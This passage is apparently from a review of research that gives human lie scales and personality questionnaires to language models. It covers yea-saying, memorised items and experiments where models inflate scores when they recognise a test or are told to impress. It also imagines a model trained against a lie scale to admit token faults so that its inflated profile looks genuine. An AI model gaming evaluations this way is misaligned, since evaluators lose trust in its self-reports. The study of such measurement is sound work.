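It isn't clear what should count as one respondent in a norm sample of language models. Meyer and colleagues count each model in its default state as one, but they consider it an open question what makes an individual model. A company can give one model a hundred different sets of instructions, and a norm sample that counted each set as a respondent would look large but contain only one set of weights.

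Uniform answers also limit what a flag can tell anyone. By the rules of probability, if 95 per cent of models get a flag, then

P(artifact given a flag) ≤ P(artifact) / 0.95

If a researcher thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a model's agreeableness was an artifact, seeing the flag could raise that to at most 63 per cent. This limit holds however well the scale works, and no choice of norms removes it. It adds to the base-rate problem that affects human screening.

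When a lie scale doesn't flag a language model, that result could be much more informative than a flag, because it is rare. The model might be unusually candid, but it might also tend to answer "true" or have learned which failings to admit.

Base models are a better comparison group because nobody has trained them to please. Plisiecki and colleagues' 67 pairs of base and post-trained models show that researchers can assemble a reasonable number. But a base model asked about its virtues mostly continues the text in a plausible way, so its answers may reflect how people on the internet fill in questionnaires. The comparison also shows only how much training raised the lie score, and that increase would be the same for Models A and B.

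### Models that already know the questionnaire

Even a little coaching made human fakers harder to catch, and a model's training text may contain a lie scale's items, its scoring rules and decades of articles about detecting liars.

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 models on four well-known inventories, none of which was a lie scale. One task gave a model the name of an inventory and the number of an item, and asked for the wording. On average, the models' versions were about as similar to the real items (0.31) as a plain definition of the trait was (0.32). But GPT-5 scored 0.67 on the Big Five Inventory, and when the researchers hid the most important word in each item, it supplied 84 per cent of the missing words.

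Models did better at identifying what the items measure and how to score them. They matched items to traits almost perfectly, scoring .94 on an index with a maximum of 1. That doesn't prove memorisation, because someone who had never seen the inventory could guess that "is talkative" belongs to extraversion. The more worrying test gave models a target score for each item and asked for the answer that would produce it. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss the target by 1.73 points on average, but GPT-5 made no errors on the Big Five Inventory, including its reverse-keyed items.

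Although a model that hits a target on request may not do so unprompted, the result shows that a current model could produce whatever profile its training rewarded, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model. Within most families, the larger models also had more knowledge of the inventories.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found much less memorisation. They asked their 37 models to recall items from the item's number or from the item before it, and counted nearly word-for-word answers as successes. The best model succeeded on 4.7 per cent of items, and 22 models never did. However, the items came from Lithuanian translations of questionnaires about work, which are probably rare in training data. One model failed to produce the Lithuanian text but wrote out lines that fit the English original. The low figures are good evidence that the models had not memorised the translations verbatim, but they provide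 little evidence about a famous English scale such as the Marlowe-Crowne.

Rewording the items is the simplest defence against memorisation. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to change the structure of each question, then checked that the new version was close enough in meaning. This helps if the model being tested has memorised exact sentences. Five of the six models in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) fit that pattern, losing accuracy when a popular set of exam questions was reworded. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, could partly reconstruct the questions without quoting them, and rewording hardly affected it, so testing that kind of memory requires entirely new material.

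A model can easily recognise the purpose of any lie-scale item of the form "I have never once...", even if it has never seen that particular sentence. New items would therefore have to hide their purpose, perhaps inside a description of an ordinary situation, and developers would also have to keep them out of public datasets.

Preparation can raise or lower a lie score. Cacioli likens post-training to coaching test-takers, on the grounds that preparation raises people's scores on under-reporting scales. That fits a model that has learned only to sound good, but one that has learned how the scale works would admit to a few faults and score lower. Ordinary post-training probably teaches a model only to sound good, though a developer could easily teach it how the scale works too.

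### Training against the scale

Imagine that customers start asking for lie scores along with personality profiles. A developer might then reward a model for approved answers and penalise it for claiming too many virtues:

reward = approval − w × lie score

The weight *w* sets the size of the penalty. The model can keep most of its reward by reporting an occasional bad habit on the lie items without changing its agreeableness answers. Better conduct does not increase the reward, because the formula does not include conduct.

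In the earlier algebra, with a = 0.2 and k = 0.8, a gain of 4 points in agreeableness comes with a lie-score gain of 3.2 in model A and 0.8 in model B. If training lowers A's lie-score gain to 0.8, then q = (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0, and A's whole score appears genuine. This is worse than having no lie scale, because it gives a researcher who would otherwise have doubted A's profile a reason to trust it.

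This can happen without the developer intending it. Choosing the version with the best lie score from several candidates has a similar effect, and so can publishing sample answers that end up in the next model's training data.

There seems to be no published study of a model trained against a lie scale. In a related study, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but did not improve broadly at predicting other kinds. The training also changed their behaviour, so they had partly learned to describe how they behaved before it. If lie items work similarly, a model trained to admit small faults would learn to give modest answers to those items and others much like them, rather than become more candid about everything, as one might hope.

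The best protection is to keep a second lie scale private and never use it for training or for choosing between versions of a model. If a model's score falls from 13 to 4 on the public scale but stays at 13 on an equivalent private one, the model has learned the public scale. If both scores fall together, the model is at least giving more modest answers to unfamiliar items too, though it could still behave exactly as it did before.

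## What happened when language models were given human lie scales

Researchers began giving lie scales to language models in 2022 and 2023, often because the scale was part of a longer questionnaire. The models in those early studies are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the studies still show how hard such scores are to interpret. Some models' answers included far more claims of virtue than people's do, while GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, scored above average on some lie scales and as low as possible on others.

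### High scores on the Eysenck scale

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, gave five models PsychoBench, their battery of 13 questionnaires. One was the revised Eysenck questionnaire, which has 100 yes-or-no questions, 21 of them on the lie scale. The prompt told each model that it was a helpful assistant and could reply only with numbers, which discouraged it from declining to answer. The researchers ran the test ten times on each model, shuffling the questions each time. They compared the results with published scores from 902 people, mainly students and teachers.

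| Respondent | Mean lie score (out of 21) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Men | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Women | 6.9 | 4.0 |

All five models scored above the human average. GPT-4's mean corresponds to a T-score of about 75 by the norms for men, high enough that a psychologist would doubt the rest of the answers.

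The standard deviations for people show how much individuals differ, while those for models show how much one model's score varied between runs. GPT-4's scores varied about as much over ten runs as scores vary among men, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero and changed only the order of the questions. A single run could easily have produced a score of 13 or 21.

Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to models' tendency to deny the bad but common behaviour that the questions describe. They call this tendency "hypocritical". But a hypocrite does the things he denies. The questionnaire can't show whether a model does them, and many of the denials are true of a chatbot.

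The researchers also tested GPT-4 with prompts written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places along the alphabet. Earlier work had found that GPT-4's safety training was less effective on coded messages. On a separate Big Five inventory, the cipher lowered GPT-4's agreeableness from 4.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, close to the human average of 3.6. Its lie score hardly changed, falling from 18.0 to 17.5. If the lie scale measured whatever had raised the agreeableness score, the lie score should have dropped further. Mistakes in decoding the cipher could have pulled agreeableness towards the middle of the scale, but they should have lowered the lie score too. The result comes from only one model, so it suggests, but doesn't prove, that agreeableness can fall without a similar fall in the lie score.

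A second experiment gave GPT-3.5 different roles to play. It scored 1.5 on the lie scale as a psychopath, 2.5 as a liar, 13.2 as an ordinary person and 17.6 as a hero, compared with 9.6 as a helpful assistant. In each role it also took TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on which the wrong answers are often popular misconceptions. It did worse on this test when playing the liar.

The lie scores reflected how virtuous the character was, not how truthfully GPT-3.5 answered. A person who wants to deceive a psychologist hides his faults, but GPT-3.5, answering as the liar, described a character with many faults. A tester who read the scores in the usual way would therefore have trusted the liar's answers and doubted the hero's.

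Huang and colleagues take the role experiment as evidence that their questionnaires are valid for language models. That is reasonable for the scales that measure traits such as psychopathy, since the villainous roles scored higher on them and also produced more unsafe text, but it doesn't follow for the lie scale. They also report that the ordinary-person role scored close to human averages, yet its lie score was nearly twice the human average. If GPT-3.5 portrays an ordinary person as that well behaved, a model can score above the human norm for reasons other than impression management.

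### Other scales and other prompts

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 several lie scales in June and July 2023. OpenAI's models tended to respond that they were AI systems without feelings, so Speed first asked GPT-3.5 to pretend that it was not an AI. When Speed asked what it was doing, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it had created a persona with positive traits, and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would. The scores therefore describe an invented person, possibly a different one in each session.

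On the Balanced Inventory, GPT-3.5 scored above the average for men on impression management and below it on self-deceptive enhancement, but its personality profile did not look best when its impression-management score was highest. The most positive Big Five profile came on 9 June, when impression management was not particularly high, and impression management peaked on 10 July, when the profile was more moderate. The two should have peaked together if the model was deliberately making itself look good, as a tester might conclude from the scores. Four sessions are too few to establish a pattern, but a tester who used these scores to find the most flattering profile would have picked the wrong session.

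Speed also tested Samson, a chatbot based on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards. It scored zero on impression management and high on narcissism and psychopathy. Safety training may have raised the ordinary model's impression-management score, but Samson may just have been playing a nastier character, like the psychopath in the role experiment.

The Coopersmith Self-Esteem Inventory has eight lie items, and a person who marks three or more of them "like me" is supposed to retake the test more honestly. GPT-3.5 marked four in one session and three in another. Someone who tossed a coin for each item would mark three or more about 86 per cent of the time, so we can learn little about GPT-3.5 from these two results.

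GPT-3.5 twice got a perfect score on the over-claiming questionnaire, which mixes real terms with invented ones, and Speed dropped the test. A perfect score doesn't show whether the model exaggerates. Any respondent who recognises every real term and no invented one has a hit rate (H) of 1 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0, so the bias measure, (H + F)/2, is always 0.5. People can overstate their knowledge only of things they don't know, and this list was too easy for a model trained on so much text.

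In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave seven models the Bidimensional Impression Management Index, which has separate scales for claims of competence (agentic) and claims of goodness (communal). Each model took it twice, five days apart, with a prompt to pretend to be human. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the others in June 2024. Scores are average ratings from 1 to 7.

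| Respondent | Agentic | Communal | Was the communal score stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering honestly | 3.41 | 3.50 | |
| GPT-3 | 3.25 | 4.00 | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 | 3.60 | no |
| GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.80 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 4.40 | yes |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 3.25 | no |
| Llama 3 | 4.60 | 5.25 | yes |
| Mixtral | 3.70 | 4.10 | no |

Bodroža and colleagues counted a score as high if it was more than one standard deviation above the human mean. Llama 3 scored high on both the agentic and communal scales by that rule, and GPT-4o scored high on the agentic scale. The researchers had expected the models generally to score high. Most communal scores were average, so they concluded that there was no strong bias in that area and that the models' high scores on prosocial traits "could be considered as true".

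The study uses a lie scale to support the models' personality scores, but the evidence is too weak for that. Six of the seven models scored above people on the communal scale, and the seven-model average was about half a standard deviation above the human mean. Three of the seven gave answers too unstable to interpret. A respondent who marked 4 on every item would also pass, with a score of exactly 4. The study did not measure any behaviour that could confirm the prosocial traits.

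The high scores are no easier to interpret. Llama 3 also scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and honesty-humility. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to be socially desirable, but that could mean it had learned either to give approved answers or to behave well.

GPT-4 had a very high lie score in the 2023 study and an average communal score in the 2024 one. The two studies used different scales, different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. When GPT-3.5 played an ordinary person, its Eysenck lie score rose from 9.6 to 13.2, although a model pretending to be human might be expected to admit to more human faults. Researchers therefore can't assume that such a prompt will lower the score or leave it unchanged.

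Researchers use these prompts because models often won't answer without them. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 questionnaires, including Eysenck's. Without a prompt, only 70 per cent of the answers were usable, because the models often replied that they were AI systems or refused to take a side. The figure rose to 90 per cent when a short prompt told them to answer as someone taking a psychological evaluation. On average, the prompt changed scores only slightly, raising some by 3.3 per cent and lowering others by 2.1 per cent. But those averages cover 112 subscales, and mentioning an evaluation probably affects lie scale scores more than most.

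### When a model agrees with almost everything

In June 2023, Speed gave GPT-3.5 all 567 items of the MMPI-2, typing them in one at a time over more than three and a half hours. At item 489, about alcohol and drugs, the model refused to go on pretending, so Speed skipped the item and finished the test in a new chat. A second attempt in July ended at item 190 because the model kept refusing.

| Scale | T-score | Usual meaning of a score like this |
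|---|---|---|
| L | 35 (lowest possible) | admits to ordinary failings |
| K | 30 (lowest possible) | not defensive, possibly disturbed |
| F | 98 | severe illness, exaggeration or an invalid test |
| VRIN | 61 | no sign of random answers |
| TRIN | 120 | extreme yea-saying |

Without the last row, these scores look like those of a very frank and very ill respondent. Several clinical scales were also high, including schizophrenia at 96 and paranoia at 83. Speed recognised that the TRIN score made the results questionable, but interpreted them anyway because VRIN was normal. But VRIN detects random answers, and someone who agrees with nearly everything isn't answering at random. TRIN was 40 points above its limit, so a psychologist who read the consistency scales first would have stopped before looking at L.

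Yea-saying can produce a low L score by itself because all 15 items earn a point for "false". Suppose a respondent answers "true" to a proportion *p* of the items, whatever they say. Then

expected L score = 15 × (1 − p)

A respondent who agrees with 90 per cent of the items would score an average of 1.5 out of 15. The same habit has quite different effects on other scales.

| Share answered "true" | L (15 items) | K (30 items) | Marlowe-Crowne (33 items) | Coopersmith lie items (8 items) |
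|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| 77% | 3.5 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 |

A respondent who agrees with more items regardless of their content looks more candid on the L and K scales and more boastful on the Coopersmith items. The Marlowe-Crowne score barely changes, because nearly equal numbers of its items are keyed true and false.

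GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77 per cent of the MMPI-2 items. If it had agreed at that rate regardless of content, it would have scored about 3.5 on L, with about a 2 per cent chance of scoring zero (0.77 to the fifteenth power). So this tendency to agree pushed the score down, but probably doesn't explain all of it. A model told to pretend to be human may also admit to wanting to swear because most humans would. That answer would describe people in general accurately, but it wouldn't be evidence that GPT-3.5 was being frank about itself.

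The clinical scores fit the same explanation. Paranoia, psychasthenia, schizophrenia and hypomania were all above 80, and most of the items on those scales are keyed "true". Hysteria, on which most items are keyed "false", was unusually low at 37. A respondent who strongly tends to agree with items would score roughly this way without having any of the disorders.

A tendency to answer "yes" may also explain why GPT-3.5 looked more candid than GPT-4 on the Eysenck lie scale, where "no" scores a point on most questions. GPT-3.5 scored 21.8 out of 24 on Eysenck neuroticism, where "yes" scores the points, but 2.3 out of 5 on Big Five neuroticism, well below the human average of 3.3. It probably answered "yes" to many of the Eysenck questions regardless of their content, which would have raised its neuroticism score and lowered its lie score.

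This also undermines the Eysencks' check for pretending, which is a negative correlation between lie and neuroticism scores across a group. Across the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, the correlation works out at −.58, so by the Eysencks' reasoning the models were pretending. But differences in yea-saying would also produce a negative correlation, because agreement raises one score and lowers the other. Five models are also too few for the figure to mean much.

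Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, tested newer models on the MMPI-2 and paid more attention to TRIN. They asked models to complete the items as 100 different characters, each described in a few sentences. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, and they excluded it because of its TRIN score. It had the lowest K score of any model and tied for the lowest L. Low scores on both scales are expected at that rate of agreement, which would give a respondent an average of 0.6 points on L.

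VRIN also helped identify unreliable profiles. Models that scored above 80 on it, the usual human limit, gave answers too inconsistent to trust, and consistency started to decline at about 60. So the MMPI's checks for random and fixed answers seem to work on language models. Researchers can use them to decide which profiles to discard, but not to tell whether the remaining ones are flattering.

The L and K scores of the remaining models are harder to interpret. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated the T-scores from a population of models, so 50 is the average for a model playing a character, and the scores can't be used to compare models with people. But they tested nine models both before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. L and K rose in six of the nine and fell in three.

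| Model | L before and after | K before and after | Depression before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46 → 62 | 46 → 62 | 45 → 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 → 54 | 39 → 52 | 58 → 44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 54 → 67 | 51 → 64 | 50 → 41 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 → 42 | 47 → 42 | 44 → 47 |
| Falcon-7B | 54 → 38 | 48 → 36 | 48 → 59 |

In the first three rows, the models claimed more virtues and admitted to fewer symptoms after training. These changes could have two explanations. Training may have pushed the models towards approved answers in general, which would be good evidence for using a lie scale. Or it may only have made them less inclined to say "true", which would have the same effect because L and K are keyed "false" and most depression items are keyed "true". Falcon-7B shows the reverse pattern, almost certainly because of how often it agreed with items. To separate the two explanations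 for the other models, a researcher would need to know how often each one said "true", or repeat the comparison with a balanced lie scale.

Vasiliuk and colleagues also compared K with results from outside the questionnaire. Among models in the Mistral family, K correlated −.89 with scores on TruthfulQA, so the less defensive models gave more truthful answers. This is some support for K as a measure of defensiveness, but the reported significance levels imply only about a dozen models, and several symptom scales were also strongly related to TruthfulQA. Models with higher K scores also wrote longer answers on two other question sets, so K may reflect some broad difference in how developers trained these models rather than defensiveness in particular. The role experiment with GPT-3.5 had the opposite result, since GPT-3.5 in the liar role had a low lie score and did worse on TruthfulQA.

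### Separating agreement from content

TRIN detects a model that answers "true" almost every time, but milder yea-saying can also distort a lie score. Meyer and colleagues measured yea-saying in their 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, with the equation that separated Marta's yea-saying from her trait score. In this equation, θ is the trait, *b* is the tendency to agree and *m* is the midpoint of the scale. Before the reverse-keyed items are flipped, a model's average ratings should be F = θ + b on forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones.

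A model might average 4.2 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3.

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.0) / 2 = 3.6

bias = (4.2 + 3.0) / 2 − 3 = 0.6

The model is moderately agreeable and tends to agree with statements in general. An inventory with only forward-keyed items would give it 4.2, which looks very agreeable. One with only reverse-keyed items would give it 3.0 after flipping, which is neutral.

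To find out whether trait or bias accounts for most of the differences between respondents, Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation between F and R. If people differ mainly in agreeableness, those with a high F should have a low R, so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, F and R will rise and fall together. In symbols, when trait and bias are independent,

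covariance of F and R = variance of b − variance of θ

Among 20,993 people, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82. Among the models, they ranged from +.61 to +.81. The researchers calculated the share of the differences that comes from bias as (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the correlation, which gives 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only reduced the correlations to between +.55 and +.74. Removing the reverse-keyed items that contained negations hardly changed the result, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain it either.

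The same reasoning applies to a lie scale. Let *v* be the level of virtue a model claims apart from its tendency to agree, *b*. A scale on which agreement raises the score, like the Coopersmith items, measures *v* + *b*, while a scale on which agreement lowers it, like L, measures *v* − *b*. If *v* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, the scores are 4.2 and 3.0, even though the model claims the same level of virtue on both.

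This can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether models with high lie scores also have inflated agreeableness scores. If all the agreeableness items are forward-keyed, the trait score is θ + b. Provided that *b* is independent of both θ and *v*,

covariance with an L-type scale = covariance of θ and v − variance of b

covariance with a Coopersmith-type scale = covariance of θ and v + variance of b

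Suppose the actual relation between θ and *v* is weakly positive, with a covariance of 0.1, and the variance of *b* is 0.4. The L-type scale gives a covariance of −0.3, so the models that claim more virtue seem less agreeable. The Coopersmith-type scale gives +0.5, which looks like strong evidence that flattery is inflating the agreeableness scores.

In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models tended to agree with items and others to disagree. That is a reason not to treat the bias as flattery or as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, since either should push most models the same way. The bias can also make a lie score too high or too low. A model that says "true" to only 20 per cent of items, whatever their content, can expect 12 points out of 15 on L and would look like an extreme liar.

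Removing the bias does not remove self-flattery. As Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, socially desirable answers end up in the trait estimate, just as Marta's exaggeration did.

The 81 to 90 per cent figure also doesn't rule out flattery that all models share, because it describes only differences between models. A bias that raised every model's agreeableness score by the same amount would not change those differences. The corrected trait scores clustered near the midpoint, which suggests that any shared bias was small in this sample. But 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and people mostly talk to larger ones.

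Yea-saying is a weaker objection to lie scores from the leading models. The ten proprietary models showed about as much yea-saying bias as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were so few models. Among the open models, size made little difference to the bias.

A researcher who gives a model a lie scale can easily check for the problem by also giving it a balanced trait inventory in the same format. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one type of questionnaire, so the inventory should provide a usable estimate of *b* for the lie items. A nearly balanced lie scale such as the Marlowe-Crowne avoids most of the problem without correction. Its score would at least reflect how virtuous the model's answers were, and the researcher could then compare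 those answers with the model's behavior.

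## Experiments that give models a reason to look good

A single lie score shows how virtuous a model's answers are, but not whether the model would have answered more plainly if the stakes had seemed lower. Psychologists studied this in job applicants by retesting the same people when no job was at stake. Retesting is much easier with a language model, because a new session normally carries no memory of the old one. A researcher can change one feature of the prompt, give the same questionnaire again and see whether the trait scores rise or fall.

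### More questions in each prompt

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, changed how many questions a model saw at once. They divided a 100-item Big Five inventory into batches of one to 20 questions and started a new session for each batch. A single question gives a model little sign that it is taking a personality test, whereas 20 make it obvious. These are GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale:

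| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations, even though it had not been asked to fake. A shift that size would take a person from a T-score of 50 to 62. When people in faking experiments answer once honestly and once faking, their scores typically move by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations.

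The other models moved less when the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten: GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48 and Llama 2 by 0.18. All of these models are several generations old, so the sizes are only of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the design.

Salecha and colleagues think the models were responding to signs of an evaluation. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. But recognition rates don't match the size of the shifts very well. The two Claude 3 models shifted by 0.62 and 0.29, and GPT-3.5 fell between them. A more direct test supports the explanation better. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five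 personality survey, a single question shifted its scores about as much as five questions did without the label, so prompt length can't be the whole cause.

The shift was about as large when the items were paraphrased, so memorised sentences are an unlikely cause. Shuffling the questions or changing the temperature also made little difference. Keying mattered more, as GPT-4 moved by 1.15 standard deviations on a version with only forward-keyed items but by 0.54 on a version with only reverse-keyed items, which contained negations.

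A good part of the shift isn't yea-saying under either of two possible explanations for the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed versions. The first is that yea-saying grows with the number of questions, which would add to the shift on the forward-keyed version and subtract from it on the reverse-keyed version. Averaging the two would then leave about 0.85 standard deviations of real movement towards approved answers. But the standard inventory mixes both kinds of item, so under this explanation its shift should have fallen between the two, and it was 1.22. The second is that the negated wording itself may have weakened the effect.

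The experiment shows that GPT-4's scores depend on how visible the test is. Without a measure of behaviour, it can't show which scores describe GPT-4 more accurately. The scores from longer prompts may be exaggerated, or the longer prompts may have brought out a more consistent character, closer to how GPT-4 treated its users. The one-question scores lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of 3, and a model with no settled way of answering an isolated question would score there too.

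In a later study with a similar design, the approved answers were probably the more accurate ones. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 on four health questionnaires. The models answered as a random member of the public, seeing either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire, with 100 runs for each. Seeing the whole questionnaire moved the score significantly towards the approved end in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire.

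| Questionnaire | Four models, items alone | Four models, items together | Published population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol (AUDIT) | 2.5 to 13.1 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

A random member of the public should on average score like the public, and all 14 of those shifts also brought the models closer to the population average. When the models answered one item at a time, they described a public with moderate to severe anxiety and depression. O'Malley uses the averages only for orientation because they come from particular samples, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter much. A researcher who assumed that the less flattering score was the honest one would have chosen the less accurate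 description of the public.

O'Malley also lists causes unrelated to looking good. A longer prompt might make the model write more clinically, or the mixture of items might pull the answers towards the middle of the scale. Some of the high anxiety scores could also come from a tendency to pick a middle option when an item is shown in isolation. The alcohol results are evidence against a simple version of that explanation, since two of the models answered near the bottom of the scale when shown the items alone. One of the two, GPT-4o mini, reported more drinking when shown the whole questionnaire.

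### Telling a model to make a good impression

Telling a model to fake makes it clearer what the researcher has changed. Okada and colleagues had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented personas. They drew each persona's Big Five profile at random, with the traits correlated as they are in people, and turned it into a description using adjectives of graded strength. Each model then answered as each persona twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give a really good impression.

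The researchers measured the effect of the instruction on each trait as follows:

shift = score when impressing − score when honest

d_z = average shift across personas / standard deviation of the shifts

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means movement in the approved direction. d_z is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, whereas Salecha and colleagues divided by the spread of scores among people. If three personas shift by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.1 and d_z is 5. If they shift by −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the average is still 0.5, but d_z is only 0.5. A large d_z can therefore mean a modest change in nearly every persona. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. In O'Malley's results, GPT-4o mini's shift on the anxiety questionnaire was 8.6 standard deviations of the model's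 own runs, but 2.4 standard deviations of human scores.

When the models rated each statement separately, all nine shifted in the approved direction on all five traits, and every shift was statistically significant. Okada and colleagues then gave them the same 60 statements as 30 forced-choice pairs of equally desirable statements, and only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

The matching began with 98 statements from the IPIP. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable it would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings. Both models were also among the nine under test, but on a sample of 100 adjectives their ratings correlated .95 with those of people. An optimisation program then searched for 30 pairs, first minimising the largest gap in desirability and then the total mismatch. The two statements in a pair had to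 measure different traits. Every trait had to appear 12 times and every combination of two traits three times, and no statement could appear twice. The average gap was 0.03 and the largest was 0.18.

| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others. | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure. | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away. | 8.07 | Make friends easily. | 8.07 |
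| Keep in the background. | 4.70 | Do not like poetry. | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces. | 1.00 | Dislike myself. | 1.02 |

The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement fits better and by how much. Okada and colleagues scored these answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a trait from a whole pattern of answers. Counting how often the respondent favors each trait's statements would produce misleading scores, because favoring one trait's statement always counts against another trait, so nobody could score high on everything. In their model, how well each statement fits depends on the respondent's traits, and the answer reflects the difference in fit between the two statements.

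Subtraction is also the reason the format resists faking. Suppose that the wish to impress adds a fixed push for every point of desirability:

rating = fit + push × desirability

comparison = (fit of second − fit of first) + push × (desirability of second − desirability of first)

If the push to impress is set at an invented value of 0.5, it gives "Respect others" a four-point advantage over "Cut others to pieces" when the model rates them separately. In the inventory's worst-matched pair, the same push gives one statement an advantage of only 0.09.

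The 41 non-significant shifts were not necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a strict correction for the number of tests, a shift must reach a d_z of roughly 0.5 to count as significant, but Okada and colleagues advise caution about anything above 0.2. Some models still shifted noticeably in the forced-choice format.

Forced choice also made the personas harder to recover. Under the honest instruction, the estimated traits often correlated more strongly with the assigned ones with ratings, although the forced-choice correlations were mostly .50 or above. At .50, the estimates account for only a quarter of the differences between personas. Part of the loss may come from forced choice giving 30 answers instead of 60.

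Another part probably comes from the matching itself, because subtraction removes anything that raises all the desirable statements together, which real virtue can do as well as faking. If post-training made a model kinder, more careful and calmer by similar amounts, its choices between equally desirable statements would hardly change. The format would then show little difference between a model whose conduct had improved and one that had only learned the approved answers. It is therefore good for comparing the shape of two profiles but poor for finding out whether a model has become better behaved overall.

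The experiment shows that current models can inflate their questionnaire scores when asked. This is partly obedience, since developers train them to follow instructions. The experiment doesn't show that they inflate their scores when nobody asks. The high correlations under the honest instruction don't rule that out, because a model could make every persona one standard deviation more agreeable than its description without changing the correlation with the assigned profiles.

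### A job interview and a court report

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, put models in a position closer to a real applicant's by describing a situation and leaving the model to work out what would look good. They measured the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy, traits that most people disapprove of. Seven models answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions per trait from TRAIT, a benchmark that asks what the respondent would do in everyday situations. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it chose a response typical of the trait.

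The baseline prompt stated that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other four prompts made the test part of a selection or court process. Two gave the model a reason to look good, one with a job at a psychological treatment centre and the other with a court review that could lead to lighter custody. A darker profile might help in the remaining two, which involved a senior job making cuts that would hurt employees and a court case in which signs of impairment could mean treatment instead of punishment.

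| Setting | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-centre job | fell in most models | fell in all seven, though several started near zero |
| Court review for lighter custody | smaller falls, with a few models flat or slightly up | mostly small falls; DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 rose |
| Job making cuts | rose in most models | rose in some models, barely moved or fell in others |
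| Court case on punishment or treatment | mixed | mixed |

Mistral Large 3 had the most room to improve on psychopathy because its baseline score was relatively high, and its score dropped substantially in both settings that rewarded looking good. Models that started near zero had little room to drop, so the size of their drop is a poor measure of how strongly they responded.

Popa and colleagues also report an index of how consistently the answers moved in one direction. It simplifies to:

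index = (answers that became darker − answers that became milder) / (total that changed + 1)

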